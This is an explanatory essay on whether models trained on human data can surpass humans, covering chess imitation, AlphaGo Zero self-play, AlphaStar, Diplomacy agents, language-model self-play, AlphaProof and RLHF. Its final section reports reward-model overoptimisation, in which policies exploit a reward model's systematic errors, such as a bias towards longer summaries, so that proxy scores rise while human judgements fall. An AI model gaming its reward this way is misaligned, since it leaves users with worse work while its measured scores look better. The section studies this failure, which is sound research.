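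Another possible explanation is that a small model playing without a view of the board can't get far beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from. Results in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) make this less likely. CHSM8 is a chess model with 210 million parameters, trained on games by players rated at least 1800. It beat the ChessFormer with a cap of 1500 by the equivalent of 363 rating points. It beat Chess-GPT by only 166 points, although Chess-GPT has as many parameters as the ChessFormer and also reads games one character at a time. A model of the ChessFormer's size can therefore play considerably better than the ChessFormer with a cap of 1500 did.

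Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors, but it doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### Choosing and combining experts

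Some people who write about a subject know it better than others. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways for a model to outperform its sources. In "skill denoising", the model removes their independent errors. In "skill selection", it answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In "skill generalization", it combines what different people know to answer questions that none of them could.

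To test these, the researchers built a collection of about 54,500 facts about invented people, places and other things, which no pretrained model could already know. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about others. The researchers turned the experts' beliefs into simple sentences, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss", trained a model on them and asked it to complete each fact.

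In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts and made errors at random. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0, but its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts at a temperature of 1. About 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer to a question. Because the other 80 give many different wrong answers, the right answer can be the most common one without having a majority.

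Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Imagine a cryptographer and a lawyer who are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples from the mixture is right 90% of the time in both fields. On a test split evenly between the two fields, the model scores 90% on average, while each expert scores 50%. This does not contradict the inequality above, which assumes that both people write equally often about everything.

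For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here $r$ is how well an expert answers a question, and $g$ is the expert's share of the text about that question. On the whole, the experts who write more about a question have to be the ones who answer it better.

In the experiment, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts, concentrated in some of 5,000 topics. An expert with accuracy $s$ on a topic wrote down each fact with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, an expert always writes about a topic they know fully, and writes about a topic they know nothing about only 10% of the time. The model's accuracy rose with $\alpha$ and came close to 100% with enough experts. Selection therefore needs people who have different areas of expertise and mostly write about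 those areas.

This is probably the main reason a language model can discuss more subjects than any one person. Selection can also overcome shared errors, if the people who share them write less about the subject than those who know better. But within a single field, selection only brings the model up to the level of the best people who write about it.

Generalisation was much harder. The researchers split the facts among experts and asked questions that required two facts from different experts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. A model with one billion parameters learned nearly all the single facts and also trained on 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. It answered 34% of the questions spanning two experts correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined examples.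 Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, while varying the phrasing of the combined examples made no difference.

Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simpler solutions, helps here. A network could memorise every combined example separately, or it could store the single facts and learn one rule for linking them. Abreu and colleagues argue that the second solution is simpler once the combined examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of the rule. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, it may well have been simpler, but the model still got most of the questions wrong, so the bias was weaker than they assume.

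Accuracy passed 60% when the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering. In the film example, it would first name the screenwriter and then the award. Each step is then a question that some expert could answer, so the task requires selection rather than generalisation. The taxonomy does not cover what Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery", and none of the experiments tests whether a model can find a fact that its sources' combined knowledge does not imply.

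### Asking for a stronger player

A model can also learn what strong play looks like if each record begins with the players' ratings. The user then asks for play at a high rating, which is called conditioning.

Maia-2 is a model that predicts human chess moves. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), it sorts players into 11 rating categories and is designed to match the play in each, including the mistakes. Its top category is "at least 2000", so users cannot ask for a player better than those in the data.

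Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, used a continuous scale instead. Their model, Allie, trained on 91 million Lichess games. It represents a rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, so a request for 2500 is 20% the weak vector and 80% the strong one. The researchers tested several versions of Allie in online games against people:

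| Version of Allie | Performance against players rated about 1100 | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on the opponent's rating, temperature of 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Conditioned on 2500, always the likeliest move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Conditioned on the opponent's rating, with added search | 1196 | 2528 |

Conditioning worked well for weak play but fell short for strong play. Against the strongest opponents, both versions without search were conditioned on a rating of about 2500, so the 124-point difference between them comes mainly from the temperature. Even the better one was 240 points below its target rating. Adding search, which looked further ahead in positions where Allie expected a person to think for longer, closed this gap but only brought Allie level with its strongest opponents. Search goes beyond imitation because it looks for winning moves,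 although Allie learned to estimate who would win from the results of human games and never copied an engine.

Conditioning also needs labels that vary with skill. Badanin trained a version of CHSM8 to follow written descriptions of playing style. Asking it to "play like an 800 rated player" or to play badly on purpose did not measurably change its strength, because none of the descriptions in its training data accompanied weak play. He also made 14 versions that each imitated one top player, including Garry Kasparov. They matched most of the players' moves slightly better than the original model did, but all stayed within 40 points of its strength. Training on a few thousand games by a great player taught the model something about that player's preferences, but not how to play at that player's level.

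Game records can begin with the result instead of the players' ratings. Suppose that 45% of players choose move A in some position and 55% choose move B, but A leads to a win 60% of the time and B only 40%. Players choose A and win in $0.45 \times 0.6 = 27\%$ of all games, and choose B and win in $0.55 \times 0.4 = 22\%$, so A accounts for 55% of the wins. A program that is conditioned on a win and plays the most likely move will choose A, although most players chose B. Conditioning on results can therefore correct an error that most players share. It isn't pure imitation, however, because the result gives the model information about whether the behaviour succeeded.

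*Decision Transformer* (2021) applied this idea to video games and simulated robots. At each step, the model receives the total reward still to come and learns to predict the next action. The user begins by asking for a high total. On some tasks, such as Pong, the model's scores closely followed the requested ones. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, users could ask for more than the best score in the data, which *Decision Transformer* describes as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

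The score requested from a model is a poor guide to how far the model can outperform its training data. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that users generally request a score above the theoretical maximum to push the model towards better play.

Asking for a high score can also make a model copy choices that succeeded by luck. If people choose between a certain reward of 50 and a 10% chance of 100, only those who gamble ever receive 100, so a model asked for 100 will always gamble and get 10 on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the method finds the best strategy only if chance plays almost no part, or if the requested score matches what the best strategy would achieve. In chess, a player may win with a bad move because the opponent missed the reply, so asking for a win can favour moves that work only against weak opponents.

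### Copying a superhuman engine

Imitation can produce much stronger play if the source is a chess engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead.

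The chess model reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level and far better than most of the people whose games supplied its training positions. Those games supplied only the positions. The model learned which moves were good from Stockfish's estimates, so if a player blundered, the estimates showed that the move was bad.

The model did not surpass the engine it copied. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2713 with 50 milliseconds per move, the same time it used to produce the estimates. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the model did so much worse against programs than against people, including that people often resign lost positions and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The model also had some help from Stockfish, which chose between the moves when several seemed almost certain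 to win.

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model trained on games involving a strong engine. The model reached an estimated rating of 2630. In both cases, somebody had to build the engine first, and Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to do much better than the engine it imitates. A perfect copy of a superhuman engine would be superhuman, but copying would not explain how to become superhuman at a task where no such engine exists.

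### How far each route goes

The table compares these results with the two higher standards for "superhuman". All the chess models here meet the lowest standard, which is being better than typical people.

| Route | Better than the people in the data? | Better than the best specialists? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing independent errors | Yes, for players rated up to 1000 or 1300 | No |
| Selecting the right expert | Yes across many fields, but not within one | No |
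| Combining experts' knowledge | Yes for simulated experts, on some questions | Untested |
| Conditioning on ratings | Not in the tests with Allie | No |
| Conditioning on results | Perhaps, on some Atari games | Not shown |
| Copying a superhuman engine | Better than most of the human players, but not the engine | Possible, but not shown |

Lee's claim that imitation "cannot" outperform humans is false if "humans" means the people in the training data. The ChessFormers outperformed those people even though nothing rewarded the models for winning, and the only change after training was the sampling temperature. The claim could still be true of the best specialists, since the ChessFormers' rating of 1500 is about 1,000 points below grandmaster level.

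Removing errors will probably also help less as the players being imitated get better. The best players make fewer careless mistakes, and nobody may yet know how to avoid many of the errors they still make. When they all choose the same wrong move, their moves alone contain no evidence that it is wrong. Correcting it requires something else, such as the results of games, search or training to win.

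## What does self-play add to imitation?

A program that plays against itself can discover errors that the best human players share, by trying other moves and seeing whether it wins more often. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Go, where DeepMind trained networks of the same design, some on human games and others by self-play.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation.

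### From predicting moves to winning games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described the first version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They began by training a network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from games on the online server KGS. It predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best previous network.

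The researchers then copied this network and trained the copy against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Its only reward was +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. The two stages used almost the same rule for changing the weights $\theta$:

$$\text{imitation: } \Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log p(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta} \qquad\quad \text{self-play: } \Delta\theta \propto z\,\frac{\partial \log p(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}$$

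In imitation, $a$ is the move a person made in position $s$, and training always makes it more likely. In self-play, $a$ is the network's own move and $z$ is the result of the game, so training makes the moves in won games more likely and the moves in lost games less likely. A bad move in a won game also becomes more likely, but over many games bad moves turn up more often in losses.

Without any lookahead, the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which simulated 100,000 continuations for each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

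Some of this advantage may come from less random move choice rather than better judgement. Both networks sampled their moves at a temperature of 1, and the ChessFormers outperformed their sources only at much lower temperatures. Training to win concentrates probability on fewer moves, so it also removes some errors that a lower temperature would have removed. The 80% figure doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from this effect.

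In the full program, which searches ahead, the imitation network was better than the self-play network at suggesting moves to examine. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning looks for the single best one.

Self-play was more useful for judging positions. AlphaGo's second network, the value network, predicts who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When they instead trained it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Self-play therefore helped partly by supplying far more independent games than the human records contained.

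AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

In 2017, DeepMind left out the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started their program, AlphaGo Zero, with random weights and the rules of the game. A single network takes a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, as well as a prediction $v$ of the result. Training repeats four steps:

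1. **Search.** The program explores continuations of the current position with 1,600 simulations. Each one follows moves that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
2. **Improved move choice.** The program counts how often the simulations tried each move and turns the counts into new probabilities $\pi_a$, from which it picks its move. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's original probabilities do.
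3. **Outcome.** The game continues in this way to the end, and the rules determine the winner. Every position gets the label $z = +1$ if the player to move went on to win and $-1$ otherwise.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the network so that $p$ moves closer to $\pi$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$. The new network then guides the next round of searches.

The loss for one position is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a\log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

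where the last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the simulations try them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. Early in a game, when the program plays moves in proportion to these counts, $\pi$ is 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06. The update then makes the second move more likely, because looking ahead showed that it was better than it first seemed.

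The middle term of the loss is a cross-entropy, as in pretraining. It trains AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate the moves the network itself chooses with the help of search. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues also imitated an engine that searches, but remained weaker than the engine. That engine never changed, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search improves whenever the network does, which gives the next network better moves to imitate.

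The game results keep this loop from reinforcing its own mistakes. If the network overrates a type of position, the search will steer towards it, the program will lose more of those games than $v$ predicted, and the update will lower $v$ for those positions. As a further safeguard, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one before it could generate training games.

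### Worse at predicting people, better at Go

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on human games from KGS and gave it the same kind of search. The table compares the networks on games between professionals, which neither had trained on:

| Measure | Human games, 3 days | Self-play, 3 days | Larger self-play network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
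| Error in predicting who won (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours while remaining worse at predicting professionals' moves. A network's prediction accuracy rises when it matches a professional's move, whether that move is good or bad, and falls when it chooses a better one.

Some of what AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play still matched human play. The larger self-play network was much stronger and agreed with professionals slightly more often. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard human corner sequences, though it later preferred variations that were previously unknown. It learned some things in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag that may cross the whole board, but AlphaGo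 Zero learned them only much later in training.

The KGS games came mostly from amateurs, so a network trained on professionals' games might have been stronger. The researchers also gave game results a weight of only 0.01 in the human-trained network's loss, to stop it from memorising them, so its errors in predicting the winner are not fully comparable with those of the self-play network.

In the best-known result, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, after training for three days rather than several months. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh took this to suggest that reinforcement learning can do much better than relying on human expertise. But the two programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same games, a newer type of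 network added more than 600 rating points, and combining move choice and evaluation in one network added about 600 more.

AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games and had some hand-designed features. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so starting from human games did not prevent it from becoming superhuman. Lee proposes a similar approach, imitating people first and then training on the result.

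### What search contributes

These are the ratings of the programs when they had five seconds per move:

| Program | Began with human games? | Searches ahead? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5,185 |

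Search adds 2,130 rating points to AlphaGo Zero's network. Without search, the network is rated nearly 700 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, so these ratings don't show that the network alone is superhuman.

Training accounts for the rest. The network began with random moves and ended close to the level of the complete system that had beaten a professional two years earlier, although it now chose each move without looking ahead. It had learned to recognise without searching much of what earlier networks could find only by searching.

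The two contributions are hard to separate completely because search also produced the moves the network trained on. The first AlphaGo's self-play network improved without any search during training, but it had already been trained on human games and learned only from the results of its self-play games.

### StarCraft

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. A player has around $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Their program, AlphaStar, first learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.

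At this point AlphaStar had an average rating of 3,699 against people online, above 84% of ranked players but well below the players it had imitated last. One possible reason is that an imitator's small mistakes lead it into situations that rarely occur in strong players' games. AlphaStar's result was also much worse than that of the ChessFormers.

After 44 days of reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played. This put it above 99.8% of ranked players. About 90,000 players were ranked on that server, so up to 180 may still have been better. AlphaStar therefore did not meet the standard of being better than the best specialists.

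Plain self-play is less reliable in StarCraft than in Go. One strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, as in rock paper scissors. A program that always trains against its latest version can go round such a cycle without getting any better. Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept copies of earlier versions in a league of almost 900 players. In many of its games, the main program met an opponent chosen with a probability proportional to

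$$(1-x)^k$$

where $x$ is the program's chance of beating that opponent and $k$ is a constant. With $k = 2$, an opponent that it beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time. The league also contained "exploiters", which trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main programs.

AlphaStar needed human games throughout its training, and the researchers call them critical to its performance. If a program that has learned to fight with ground units builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so training steers it away from aircraft before it can learn to use them well. Discovering good use of aircraft by chance would take a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. AlphaStar was therefore penalised for moving too far from the imitation network's choices, and at times rewarded for following building plans from human games.

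### Diplomacy and the problem of partners

Human games play a different role in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Each usually needs help from others, though only one can win outright. Research has focused on the "no-press" version, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA with no human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, an agent trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also did badly against six agents trained on human games. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked well only when the other players used it too.

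DORA also did poorly against people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament of 200 games with four agents and 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. DORA came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Its average score was 13%, slightly below the 14.3% that seven equal players would each average.

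Starting from imitation isn't enough to fix this. A version of DORA that began with a network trained on human games still drifted away from human play during self-play. The researchers' solution was a new agent, Diplodocus, that remains tied to human behaviour. During planning, each player $i$ tries to maximise

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward, $\pi_i$ is the player's strategy and $\tau_i$ is the strategy of a network that imitates people. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ is from $\tau_i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this distance costs. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best choice gives each move $a$ a probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the expected reward for that move.

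Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B's expected reward is 0.1 higher. With $\lambda = 1$, the player chooses B 22% of the time, hardly more often than people do. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it chooses B 40% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$, it almost always chooses B. Diplodocus models players as having a range of values of $\lambda$, so it predicts fairly human moves for them, but it uses a low value to choose its own move.

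Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in the tournament, with average scores of 27% and 26%. The best-placed human player, who came second, averaged 25% over 13 games. Because the margins of error were several percentage points, Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in that group, but do not claim that it is better than the best human players.

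Agents may also be able to learn to cooperate with people without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) argue that self-play agents fit their training partners too closely. They trained an agent to cooperate with a varied population of self-play agents, including earlier and less skilled versions of them. With new human partners, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play, and higher than agents trained with a model of human players. However, Bakhtin and colleagues note that methods of this kind had worked only in simplified settings.

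### When playing oneself leads to improvement

Go suits self-play because one player's gain is the other's loss. In any balanced two-player game of this kind, a suitable self-play method approaches a strategy that will not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. In a cooperative game, many conventions can work equally well, and self-play does not favour the ones people use. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

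Self-play also needs an exact result for every game. Even in Go, the scoring rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories, so AlphaGo Zero trained with rules that a computer can apply to any final position. No comparable rules determine which of two essays or jokes is better.

Self-play also requires playing millions of games quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. At 150 moves per game, playing them one after another would have taken more than nine years, so it played many at once. This is possible when a computer can simulate the whole task, but a program can't practise medicine or run companies millions of times to see what works.

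### Self-play for language models

Mathematics and programming come closest to meeting these conditions, since a computer can check many of the answers. Neither has a winner, so researchers usually have one copy of a model set tasks and another copy solve them. All the systems described here start from a pretrained model, which can already use English and solve some of the tasks.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a single model both set tasks and solve them. It wrote small programs, then tried to work out a program's output from its input, its input from its output, or the program itself from examples of both. Running the code checked each answer. If the model solved a task in a share $s$ of its attempts, it received a reward of $1-s$ for having set the task, or nothing if all or none of the attempts succeeded. This encourages hard tasks, much as AlphaStar's league favoured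 difficult opponents, but not impossible ones.

*R-Zero* (2025), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, trains two copies of a model with no external check. One copy is rewarded most for writing questions on which the other's answers split about evenly. The other copy then trains on its own most common answer as if it were correct, so when its answers share an error, it can learn that error. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

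*SPIRAL* (2025), by Liu, Guertler and colleagues, returns to real games. Copies of a language model play each other at simple ones, such as noughts and crosses or Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, and the rules determine the winner. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone improved the model's reasoning outside the games more than imitating 25,000 expert games did.

Wei, Sun and colleagues applied self-play to software repair in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). Their model inserts a bug into existing software, along with tests that define the bug, and then tries to repair it. People wrote the software but did not have to describe the bugs.

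The table shows the gains over each starting model:

| Work | Who sets the tasks | What checks them | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | The model | Running the code | 5.0 points in coding and 15.2 in mathematics (7 billion parameters) |
| *R-Zero* | A copy of the model | A majority vote of the model's answers | 6.5 points in mathematics (4 billion parameters) |
| *SPIRAL* | A copy of the model, as opponent | The rules of the game | 8.6% in mathematics (4 billion parameters) |
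| Self-play SWE-RL | The model | Software tests | 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks |

The gains come from different benchmarks and starting models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Each gain is measured against the same model's earlier performance, not against people's, and none shows skill beyond that of human specialists. The models were small and started far below that level. Whether reward gave them new abilities or made them use existing ones more reliably is a separate question.

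Larger models seem to gain more from self-play. In *Absolute Zero*, the average gain across coding and mathematics was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. A stronger starting model can set itself more useful tasks and is more likely to solve some of them, which would explain this pattern, although three models are a small sample.

### AlphaProof

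DeepMind's AlphaProof came much closer to the best people. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. As in AlphaGo Zero, a network guides a search, and successful searches become training data for the network. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which started from random weights, AlphaProof's first learned from text about mathematics and code, and then from proofs that people had written in Lean.

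A language model produced AlphaProof's training problems by translating about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements, often making several versions of the same problem. Many translations were inaccurate, but this matters less than it would in imitation, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and AlphaProof can learn by proving or disproving it.

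When AlphaProof's first attempts at an especially hard problem all fail, it gets no reward to learn from. It then generates many variations of the problem, including easier ones, and trains on them before trying the original again.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It failed on the other two, both in combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

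## Can training on human judgements take a model past human level?

Skills such as summarising, persuading and joking have no exact rules for success, but developers can train for them using a reward model. The reward model scores outputs in place of human judges, because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could give by hand.

### From comparisons to a reward

A person reads two outputs for the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each output a score $r$, and the difference between the scores determines how likely the person is to prefer A:

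$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training minimises cross-entropy loss, as in pretraining, but over two options instead of a whole vocabulary.

Developers then train the language model, which they call the policy, to raise its score. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, it receives

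$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty keeps the outputs varied, and also keeps them similar to those on which the reward model trained. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, stayed close to human play in the same way, with $\lambda$ in the place of $\beta$.

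### Why judging can be enough

Many people who can't write a good joke can tell which of two jokes is funnier. Suppose the quality of a model's jokes follows a bell curve, and someone always picks the best of 16. On average, the chosen joke will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than 96% of the jokes the model writes. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it makes good outputs more common and then samples again from the improved model.

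Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, expect reward models to be more practical than demonstrations for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time. They also point out that imitation training penalises all departures from the human text alike. It may penalise a model no more for inventing a fact than for picking a different synonym, but a person comparing two summaries can judge the invented fact to be much worse.

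However, this only works for qualities the judge can recognise. A reader who can't follow a proof will reward one that merely looks convincing. Combining many people's comparisons can remove their independent errors, as majority voting does, but the reward model will learn any errors they share.

### The summarisation result

Lee's claim that RLHF had already produced models better than humans rests on an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which models summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and the researchers collected 123,169 posts with such summaries. They first trained GPT-3-style models to imitate the summaries. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and trained the policy against it.

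The paid judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained to imitate the posters, without feedback, the figure was just 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won about 70% of its comparisons, or about 65% after a correction for its summaries being longer than the posters'. The judges gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size.

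All the models in this comparison always chose the most likely next token, so a difference in sampling temperature doesn't explain the gap. Such a difference may have contributed to AlphaGo's advantage over its imitation network. A model that imitated skilled writers might also have beaten the posters, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test this. They paid for thousands of hours of work to collect the human comparisons, and did not spend a similar amount on high-quality summaries for another model to imitate.

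The posters were probably fairly easy to beat. They were ordinary Reddit users, and the judges rated how well a summary would inform someone who could not see the post. The posters probably had a different aim, since their readers had the whole post in front of them. In one example, a man asks for advice about cycling to the beach for his first ever date. His own summary leaves out the cycling and suggests that he has just come out of a three-year relationship, while the model's summary mentions the cycling and says that it is his first date. This result shows that a model can outperform the people in its data, but not that it can outperform professional editors, who did not take part.

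The same paper adds to the evidence against Lee's claim that imitation "cannot" outperform people. On a standard collection of news articles, a model called T5, trained only to imitate the reference summaries, wrote better summaries than the references when sampled at a low temperature. These references were even easier to beat, since the judges preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

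### What happens under stronger optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Judges preferred the summaries after light optimisation. As the policies moved further from the starting policy, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the judges liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the judges' preferences.

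A reward model makes small systematic errors, and training on its scores favours outputs that benefit from them. One reward model, for example, was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised language models against these proxies.

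They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that the penalty above limits. For best-of-$n$, this divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the best of 1,000 is about 6 nats from the start and the best of 60,000 about 10. The gold score followed

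$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each experiment, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gold score is highest at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond this point, choosing from more answers makes the chosen one worse, although its proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

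Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. True quality then rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Since it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or some other failure is involved.

Better reward models delayed overoptimisation. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. The penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given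 distance from that model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

These experiments measure agreement with another model rather than with people. But Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human judges, so the pattern probably does not come from using a model as the judge.

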